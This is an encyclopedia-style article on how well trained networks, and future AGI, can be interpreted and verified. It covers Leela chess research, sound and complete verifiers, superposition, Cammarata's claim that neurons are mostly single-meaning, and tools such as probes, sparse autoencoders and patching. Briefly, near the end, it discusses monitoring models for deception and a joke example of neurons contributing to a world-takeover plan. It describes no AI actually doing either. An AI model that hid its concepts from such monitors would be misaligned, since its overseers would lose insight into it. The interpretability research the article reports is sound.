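# Interpretability and verifiability of artificial general intelligence systems

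## What it means to interpret, explain and verify a system

The interpretability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people can work out why it does what it does. Its verifiability is the degree to which they can establish that it meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long asked both questions about machines, but the questions are harder to answer for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or surpasses people across most cognitive tasks, because the people examining it may be less able than the system. Chess is a small version of this problem, limited to one domain, in which machines already play better than any person.

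Chess programs on ordinary computers have beaten the strongest human players since the mid-2000s. Leela Chess Zero, usually known as Leela, is among the best of them. According to *Chessformer* (2026), it has defeated Stockfish, the perennial computer chess champion, in several online tournaments. Leela is open source, so anyone can download it and read every number in it.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, gave Leela's network a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network assigned a probability of 28.8% to the mate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. In a real game, Leela combines the network with a search through possible continuations, which ought to find a mate in one. Nobody could read the reason for the network's preference directly from its file, so Lin and colleagues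 trained simpler components to stand in for the network's own, altered them, and watched which moves became more or less likely. This gave them a partial answer. The network seems to overrate defensive duties connected with a pawn on g2, which they offer as a possible mechanism. They describe the internal computation of such networks as "largely opaque". A system is opaque in this sense if a given observer cannot follow its workings, even with full access to them.

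### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation that consists of very simple steps. The basic unit, a neuron, takes in some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

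The weights $w_i$ stay fixed once training ends, while the output $a$, called an activation, changes with the input. A layer is a set of neurons that process the previous layer's output in parallel. The weights and constants together are usually called parameters.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a 15-layer version of the chess network Leela. Each layer outputs 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations for a single position. The network converts the final layer's activations into a probability for every legal move and a forecast of the game's result. Like language models, it is a transformer, so its layers can move information between squares, as a language model's layers can between words.

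No person chooses the weights. Leela plays games against itself, and before each move a search, guided by the current network, explores continuations and counts how often it visited each candidate move. Write $\pi(m)$ for the share of visits that went to move $m$ and $p(m)$ for the probability that the network gave it. Training measures the mismatch as

$$L = -\sum_m \pi(m)\,\log p(m)$$

and shifts each weight a little in whichever direction lowers $L$. It corrects the forecast of the result in a similar way, against how the game actually ended. Then it does this again, over a very large number of positions.

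Leela's designers wrote the rule for adjusting its weights, but not the resulting values. A programmer can usually say what a given line of an ordinary program is for. Leela's designers can say only that a given weight's value, together with all the others, made the mismatch small.

This is why full access to a network's weights is not enough to understand it. A patient person could use the weights to calculate any of the network's outputs by arithmetic and still not know the reason for that output. Yampolskiy (2019) writes in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that an exact report of the whole network is just a copy of the network. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses "interpretability" broadly enough to include access, openness and documentation, but treats these as independent of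 whether anyone can analyse the computation as an algorithm. Leela is about as open as software gets, but people can follow only fragments of what it computes. The makers of more general systems report the same difficulty. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*).

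### Predicting, explaining, interpreting, verifying, trusting

A good mechanic can predict what an engine will do, explain a fault to its owner, point to the part responsible, check the engine against the manual and rely on it for a long drive. Someone who can do one of these things with a trained network may not be able to do the others, though people tend to treat the abilities as one because they so often occur together elsewhere.

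Prediction is the easiest of these abilities to have without the others. A second copy of Leela's network, given the same position, predicts the first copy's output exactly, but its owner learns nothing about why the network produced that output. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a network that predicts experiments well is useful to science even when nobody can explain how it does so, but that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep understanding. Not every philosopher would accept this. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) relates the question to an old dispute between realists, who want science to uncover what is really there, and instrumentalists, who ask only that it predict what people can observe. Even an instrumentalist could object that the copy predicts one case at a time, by running it, and so gives no warning about situations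 that nobody has thought to try.

An explanation answers somebody's question. *GFGE* (2026) treats explanation as both a process and a product, and as dependent on what the recipient already believes and knows. In a position where most chess players would capture on h5 with a rook, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, moved its queen to c1. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, explain the move as a way to regroup the pieces towards the queenside. This teaches a chess player a reason why the move is good, but it is not a reliable description of what the network computed or a basis for predicting AlphaZero's next game. A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the output.

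A network does many things, so researchers who want a faithful explanation must still choose which of them to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network has no single correct explanation, but that finding the best one becomes an objective problem once researchers specify what they want explained, which kinds of explanation they will accept and which data they will use.

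Interpreting a mechanism means identifying its internal parts and how they produce the output. Research on Leela, a chess-playing neural network, has so far fallen short of this. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) shows that Leela represents future moves internally and that its output depends on them. In positions where Leela finds a single best line, a simple probe trained on its activations recovered the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traces the effect up to seven moves ahead and shows that it varies a great deal from position to position.

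Someone who knew only about this look-ahead mechanism would expect the network to play the winning line whenever it has found one internally. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzle positions where an intermediate layer ranks the right move first but the network outputs a different one. In 45.6% of them, the winning line ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, but the late layers shift towards safe play. When the researchers steered the network against this shift, they recovered the right move in 71.7% of the cases. People who had found a real mechanism would therefore still have predicted the wrong move, because their interpretation was incomplete. Someone who also knew about the late shift would predict better, so the result is not evidence that a complete interpretation would fail to predict.

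One remedy is to require forecasts from every interpretation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes "prediction" in the machine-learning sense, meaning any model output, from prediction in the scientific sense, meaning a statement made in advance about what will happen under changed conditions. In its machine translation example, a system might represent gender directly or use professions as a proxy for it. Repeating the analysis supports both interpretations, and researchers can tell them apart only by testing the system on inputs unlike its training data.

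A system can be verified without being interpreted or explained. Suppose a short program removes every illegal move from Leela's options before the choice is final. Anyone who proves that this program is correct also proves that no illegal move reaches the board, whatever the network's weights are. They don't need to know how the network ranks moves, or even that it is a network.

Trust is the readiness to rely on a system without checking it each time. A chess player who follows an engine's suggestion because of its strong record may not have predicted or understood the move, and has no proof that it is sound. Such trust is often reasonable in chess, where the engine's record is long and new games resemble past ones. A record is weaker support when people are about to use a system for something new.

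### Verification and validation

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification asks whether the system meets the specification. Formal verification answers with a mathematical proof about the system or a model of it, and empirical verification with support from tests, audits and observed use. Validation asks something else, namely whether the specification is what people want. (Usage varies, and some workplaces treat the two words as synonyms.)

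*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a program that meets its specification but not its owner's needs. The program runs a bottle factory to maximise productivity. It succeeds, and the owner goes bankrupt with a large stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that the machines should have stopped six months earlier. A proof that the program maximises productivity would not have prevented the bankruptcy.

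People may also state exactly what they want and have no way to show that a system delivers it. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) separates this difficulty from that of stating the intention correctly, and warns that validation requires people to fix their intention before they see the outcome. Otherwise they can call any bad result "unintended" afterwards, and the claim that a system went against their intentions becomes nearly impossible to refute.

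### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier, which may be a program or a person, is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets the specification.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) contains a specification simple enough to check by hand, which requires the output to be at least 1 for every input $x$ within 0.1 of 1. The system $f(x) = x$ violates it, since an input of 0.99 gives an output of 0.99. A second system, the network $g(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x) + 1$, meets the specification because the outputs of its two identical neurons cancel, so it always outputs exactly 1.

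We can apply two verifiers to this pair. The interval verifier tracks only the range of values each neuron can take, so it does not use the fact that the two neurons in $g$ always have the same value. It approves a system if the final range stays at or above 1. For $f$ it computes the range 0.9 to 1.1. For $g$ it subtracts one range of 0.9 to 1.1 from another and adds 1, which gives 0.8 to 1.2. The spot-check verifier runs the system on the inputs 1, 1.05 and 1.1 and approves it if all three outputs are at least 1.

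| Verifier | $f$, which breaks the specification | $g$, which meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | Withholds approval (correct) | Withholds approval (false alarm) |
| Spot-check | Approves (missed violation) | Approves (correct) |

The interval verifier is sound and incomplete. Its ranges can be too wide but never too narrow, so it can raise false alarms but never misses a violation. The spot-check verifier is complete and unsound, because every system that meets the specification passes, but so do many that violate it on unchecked inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms.

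Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. In practice, researchers usually keep soundness and give up some completeness. All the methods that *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) surveys are sound, but only some are complete. It also allows a verifier a third answer, "unknown", which is what the interval verifier should return for $g$.

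### Three senses of "exceeds human understanding"

The phrase covers at least three conditions, and a system can be in one of them without the others.

A system may be too large for a person to inspect in full. *Chessformer* reports 191 million parameters for one version of Leela's network. Reading one parameter per second without stopping would take about six years. This can be true even of a system whose parts are all easy to understand, such as a large payroll database.

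A system may use concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activations for patterns that appear in its own games but not in human games. They then showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who afterwards got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. So people can sometimes learn concepts that they lacked. The sample was small, though, and because the researchers had kept only concepts that they could first teach to another program, the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that are hard to teach.

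A system may also reach results that people could not, even when a programmer can explain every rule in it. Early chess engines, for example, used human chess knowledge, and Schut and colleagues note that their superhuman strength came from examining vastly more variations than a human player can.

These conditions call for different remedies. When the obstacle is size, people can divide the work or give it to a machine, but when a concept is missing, somebody has to learn it. A result that people could not have found themselves may be easy or hard to check, regardless of how hard it was to find.

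### Where the question comes from

Wiener raised most of this in 1960, citing a checkers program as evidence. The program adjusted how it weighted the factors in a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such techniques deprive designers and operators of an "effective understanding" of how the machine reaches its conclusions and what its operations are really for.

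Wiener allowed that people might, in principle, eventually comprehend every element of any machine's behaviour, but he worried that they might do so only long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism no longer helps. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere, he wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In later terms, he was asking for validation before the machine starts, because he expected no chance to correct it afterwards.

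The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later went further, arguing in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) that no chain of checkers can provide complete certainty about a proof or a program. In a 2019 paper, he added that some decisions of advanced AI systems will have no explanation that is both fully accurate and possible for people to understand. If Wiener is right that people understand machines too late, slowing a machine down or studying it longer before use would help, but on Yampolskiy's account there would still be some things nobody could explain or verify.

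## Why the insides of trained networks are hard to read

How opaque a system is depends on who is trying to understand it. Someone who has never programmed cannot follow a payroll program that its author reads easily, and that author may be unable to follow a trained network that a specialist with good tools can partly understand. Calling a system opaque is therefore incomplete without saying to whom, and whether more work would change that. Whether Wiener or Yampolskiy is right about neural networks depends on what makes the networks hard to read.

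### Opacity that more work could remove

Jenna Burrell, a sociologist who studies technology, traced opacity to three sources in 2016. Companies and governments keep systems secret, and most people have no training in reading code. Even a trained reader who has the code faces a mismatch between machine learning, which adjusts a huge number of values at once to fit data, and human reasoning, which handles a few factors at a time and wants a meaning for each. (Secrecy counts as opacity only in Burrell's wider use of the word, since it is a lack of access.)

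Publishing a network ends the secrecy, and teaching people gives them the training they lack, but the mismatch remains. This is why experts can follow so little of the chess network Leela, even though its weights are public.

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished temporary from permanent opacity. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Whether a trained network is essentially opaque depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, a network with 191 million parameters is essentially opaque to all humans, but so is a long weather simulation whose equations scientists wrote themselves. If the relevant elements are a manageable number of larger parts, the network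 is opaque only until somebody finds them.

In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. Run transparency is unusually easy to get for a neural network, since researchers can record every activation, turn off any neuron and repeat the run. But they lack functional transparency, because the algorithm was produced by training and not written by a person.

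More work might produce a short description of how a trained network works, but there is no guarantee. A network that does well at a wide range of tasks may have no such description, because much of what it has learned is detail about the world. In that case, researchers looking for an algorithm would find a very long catalogue of those details instead.

### Neurons with several meanings

The catalogue is possible only if people can find entries for it, and neurons are the obvious candidates. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, such as the colour red or the presence of a dog's snout. If each neuron stood for one feature, people could label the neurons and read the network's activity from the labels.

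Some neurons do work like this. Many in the early layers of InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, respond to curves. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that look unrelated. The best-known example, also in InceptionV1, responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to a description quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

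Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, examined one explanation. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. They built a very small network that receives five features, squeezes them into two numbers and tries to recover the original five. (The two numbers stand in for two neurons here.) Each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, which is a pair of weights. If $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input, the two neurons hold

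$$h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + \dots + x_5w_5$$

and the network's estimate of each feature is

$$x'_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Training penalises the squared difference between $x_i$ and $x'_i$, with more weight on the more important features.

What the network learns depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how rarely each one occurs. When all five are usually present, the network stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. As the features become rarer, it stores four and then all five, with their directions spaced around a circle like the corners of a pentagon.

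Suppose the pentagon is perfectly even, each direction has length 1, and we name the features A to E in order around the circle. The two neurons then hold these values when one feature is present at full strength:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 changes with every feature, so it is polysemantic. An observer who sees a value of 0.31 in neuron 1 cannot tell whether the input contained B, E or a faint A. Someone who also reads neuron 2 can tell, but only if they know the five feature directions.

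The network estimates each feature using the product $w_i \cdot h$. When only A is present, this product is 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The two values of 0.31 are interference, since neither B nor E is present. Taking the maximum with zero removes the negative values, and setting every $b_i$ to −0.31 removes the small positive ones too. This correction also lowers the estimate for A to 0.69, but longer directions and a larger correction would restore it to 1.

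The trouble starts when two features occur together:

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network outputs A and B correctly. When A and C are present, their arrows add up to one that points at B, so the network outputs B, which is absent, and omits A and C.

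This error is serious, but it is rare if the features are sparse. If each of five features occurs independently in 1% of inputs, only about one in fifty of the inputs that contain any feature contain two or more. The network can then store all five, three more than it otherwise could, with little error. If each feature occurs in half of all inputs, 81% of inputs contain two or more, and the overlap causes too much error. Large networks have room for more features, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

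Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks with artificial data, but wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later experiments on language models found both neurons that each respond to a single feature and features that seem to overlap across several neurons.

Finding a polysemantic neuron also does not establish superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic, the simplest of which needs only two features and two neurons. For example, redness might raise both neurons' activations equally, while roundness raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions are perpendicular, so they do not interfere, and the network still uses two dimensions to represent two features. Changing the axes would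 separate them.

### The attempt to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In 2023 a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to try to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an earlier language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activation at every word or part of a word, then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The explanation's score measured how closely the predictions rose and fell with the real activations. A perfect match scored 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations scored about 0.

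GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. Researchers interpreted only 1.7% of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that this was by the project's most generous measure.

The result was consistent with the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but a low score can have other causes. GPT-4 may have missed a pattern, described it badly, or described it well and then predicted the activations badly. A neuron may also have a meaning that doesn't fit in a short sentence. So 1.7% is the share of neurons that this procedure could explain, not an upper limit on what people or better tools might explain later.

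### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata now believes the field, himself included, misread the evidence. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an essay published by the AI company Goodfire on 15 October 2026, he returned to the cat-and-car neuron, which he and others had presented in 2020 as a classic example of mixed concepts. He looked at the familiar grid of images and asked what single feature they might share. His answer was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

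The new description covers more than the two original cases. According to HeadTopics, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times reports that foxes' faces activate it but a dobermann's does not, although a detector for animal faces should respond to both. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

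This is better evidence than a label that fits only the images it was based on. With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common between almost any two things, so a unifying description is of little use until it predicts responses to new inputs. Cammarata makes a similar complaint about older work. According to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, he attributes the early failures partly to evaluations that a plausible but incorrect explanation could pass.

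He calls the process behind most of the remaining cases recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern starts to detect related patterns too, and can then extend to patterns related to those. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Unlike superposition, which combines unrelated patterns because they rarely occur together, recursive generalization combines related ones, even if the relation is hard to see from outside.

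The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in his newsletter thezvi, including its discussion of a neuron that seemed more likely to be an arbitrary mixture. It fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". He concludes that calling a neuron polysemantic often describes the observer more than the neuron. Sometimes the tools or the explanation are poor, and sometimes the network learned badly. He still considers superposition a possible cause but thinks it matters much less than researchers supposed.

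He may also be changing what an explanation of a neuron should look like. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them as control flow, which lets some signals through and blocks others. On that view, monosemanticity, or having a single meaning, is "almost the wrong question".

Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a more recent model from Alibaba, he counts the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity as separate "poles", because a neuron in such a model can go strongly negative as well as positive. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

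Cammarata also argues that a map of a network gets easier to extend as it fills in, because each explanation has to fit the neurons around it. He therefore thinks it may be simpler to understand a whole network than to search it for one vague concept such as "deception", which may turn out to consist of many finer parts. The strongest version of this hope is that reading neurons is most of what interpretability needs, which he calls highly speculative. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) also describes the essay as a working hypothesis. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that a technical paper on the language-model experiments is still to come. HeadTopics, writing after Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October, notes that the work has not been peer reviewed.

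### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is good work, rightly warns against comparing the old and new figures and concluding that interpretability improved fiftyfold in three years.

| | 2023 study | GPT-2 XL sample | Qwen3-32B audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |
| What it counts | neurons | neurons | poles |
| Test | short explanation predicts activations well | one main meaning | one main job, offshoots allowed |

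The 70% and 1.7% figures are for the same network, but they measure different things. "Responds mainly to V shapes" could be a fair summary of what a neuron does and still poorly predict how strongly it responds to a particular picture, so the same neuron could fail the 2023 test and count as a success in 2026. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, since a random sample of 500 should give a result within about four percentage points of the truth.

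The 90% figure also comes from a different network and counts poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron, rather than whole neurons. If a neuron has one meaning at its positive end and an unrelated one at its negative end, an ordinary count would class it as polysemantic, but this count treats it as two poles with one meaning each.

The pentagon also shows how much the threshold matters. Neuron 1 reaches 1.00 for A but only 0.31 for B and E, so an auditor who looked only at strong positive activations would conclude that it detects only A, even though the network was built to have superposition. According to HeadTopics, the Qwen3-32B figures also depend on thresholds. Outsiders can't tell by how much until the technical paper appears.

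### What the replies dispute

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" shows why the definition matters for monitoring. Cammarata can suggest how one meaning might have grown out of the other, but a person monitoring the model still has to know about both, because the phrase can activate the neuron without the letters.

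This disagreement is partly about wording, and better experiments could settle some of it. If a description of a neuron's main function predicts its activations on new text, including the weak ones, Nanda's complaint is weaker. If the description predicts only the strongest activations, Cammarata has found where the neuron is most active but has not explained much of what it does.

Nanda's other objection would hold even if every label were right. Networks compute with combinations of neurons, and knowing what each neuron mainly does does not reveal what the combinations do. In a deliberately silly example that Hindustan Times attributes to the debate, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. There are also too many combinations to check easily, since GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting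 larger groups. Most pairs presumably do nothing of interest together, and Cammarata's point that explanations constrain one another would help narrow the search. It would not give someone checking for dangerous behaviour the guarantee they would like, that the search had missed nothing.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata is counting poles with a recognisable job, and researchers could label most of those while understanding very little of how the model works.

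One observer whom Mowshowitz quotes noticed that people at OpenAI who do not work on interpretability were ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers said it was fine.

### Circuits made of neurons

Nine months before the essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provided a different kind of evidence, which suggested that neurons are more usable than many researchers thought. The paper is about circuits, small sets of internal parts that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the first one's activations in more readable units. Arora and colleagues asked whether the original neurons would work as well.

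They used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. "The athlete that the managers like", for example, should continue with "does" and not "do". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the top contributors and held all the others at their average activation. Write $m$ for the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, and $m_0$ for that preference when every unit is at its average. The circuit's faithfulness is then

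$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m_0}{m(\text{whole model}) - m_0}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference. The reverse test held the circuit at its average and left everything else running, which should make the preference vanish. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, so neuron circuits were about as small as those built from learned features.

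Earlier comparisons favoured learned features over neurons for two reasons that have little to do with what the neurons represent. First, researchers measured the layer's output after a further set of weights had mixed the neurons together. Using the activations from before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they estimated each neuron's contribution with a noisier method. A less noisy one closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features.

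This supports Cammarata's argument that people can study a network's own parts without first untangling them. Studying those parts directly also avoids a source of error, because a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network. In another experiment, the model was given a city and had to work out its state, then name that state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that encode the state, and changed the model's answer by altering them.

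But the neurons in a small circuit may each have more than one meaning. Some of the 200 neurons might respond to a dozen unrelated things in other sentences, and the agreement test would not detect it. Superposition is also compatible with this result, since a feature that overlaps with others across five neurons adds only five neurons to the circuit. And sceptics can point out that even verb agreement, which a child learns as a simple rule, takes a couple of hundred neurons working together. Arora and colleagues could find the combination because they knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and could measure it, whereas Nanda worries about combinations that nobody has thought to look for.

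## Explaining a network by its mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network by identifying its internal parts and how they produce its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can take the network apart and work out what each piece does. Starting with a concept usually takes less work, but the results only cover that concept. Taking the network apart can reveal things nobody expected. For example, one small network had learned to do modular addition (the kind used for hours on a clock) with Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

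### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is the simplest tool for looking for a chosen concept, such as the past tense, in a network's activations. Researchers record the activations $h$ at one layer for many sentences, label each sentence as past tense or not, and train weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for past-tense sentences and negative for the others. If the probe also works on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe that recovered Leela's future moves worked similarly.

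A probe cannot show that the network uses this information, because the tense may be easy to read from a layer even if no later layer uses it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes a large number of activations from one layer and learns a dictionary of features, usually many more than the layer has neurons. For each activation $h$ it computes feature strengths $f$ and then a reconstruction $\hat h$:

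$$f = \max(0,\; W_1h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero, so a few features account for each activation. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between this sparsity and the autoencoder's accuracy.

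The pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues, which packs five features into two neurons, shows what the penalty does. When only feature B is present, the neurons hold 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder that has learned all five directions can reconstruct these values as B at strength 1, or as A and C at strength 1.62 each. Both reconstructions are exact, so the error term is zero for both. The total strength is 1 for B and 3.24 for the pair, so the penalty favours B, which is correct. But when the input really contains A and C at equal strength, the penalty still favours B, because the pair produces the same neuron values as a weaker B. Using the penalty therefore amounts to assuming that the description with the least total strength is the true one.

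A person or a language model still has to name each feature, usually by looking at the passages that activate it most. A name that fits is weaker evidence than it looks, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature and had to use it to tell which highlighted words really activated the feature.

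In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The descriptions did no better than chance in a control where each occurrence of a word got new random numbers, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

A network that has learned nothing can still have features that people can describe. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Most words are rare, and a random network passes on each word's identity in a scrambled but consistent form. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to one word, and the description of that feature will be accurate even though it doesn't describe anything the network learned.

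In deeper layers of the trained models, however, a typical feature responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. The result is therefore evidence that the usual score fails to measure what autoencoders find in trained networks, not that they find nothing real. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also wider for the smallest models. The obvious remedy is to run the random control routinely, and it would also be worth running for Cammarata's counts of neurons with one main meaning.

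### Patching and circuit tracing

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a particular part to produce its output. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy that part's activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. For example, they might run it on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of China is", then copy some of the activations at the word "China" into the run about France. If the output changes from Paris to Beijing, those activations carried the information about the country. Setting a part's activation to zero or to its average is a cruder test, since it shows whether the part matters but not what information it carried.

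Unlike probing, patching gives causal evidence, but that evidence can mislead. Patching may put the network in a state that no real input produces. And if two parts can do the same job, patching either one alone may change nothing, even though the network needs at least one of them.

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find the whole route from input to output for one prompt. They replace some of the network's parts with more readable features, like those of a sparse autoencoder, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The result is a graph of the computation on that prompt. Lin and colleagues used a similar method to study Leela. The graph describes the substitutes, so it remains a hypothesis about the original network until researchers patch the original and see the predicted change.

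### Putting activations into words

Two methods published in 2026 turn activations into text that people can read directly, one as a list of words and the other as several paragraphs of prose.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July. At each word position, a language model keeps a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The lens estimates how a small change to these numbers at one layer would affect what the model says later. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the numbers at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those at the last layer and the same or a later position. The lens for layer $\ell$ is an average of derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts:

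$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores, ranks words by how strongly the activation tends to make the model output them, now or later. The averaging separates this general tendency from how the model uses the activation in one particular prompt. Each word in the vocabulary also has its own direction at each layer, which researchers can use to add or remove that word's concept.

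In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (May 2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a single activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ about it. The other receives only $z$ and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat h$. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, so the text should contain whatever is needed to recover the activation. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

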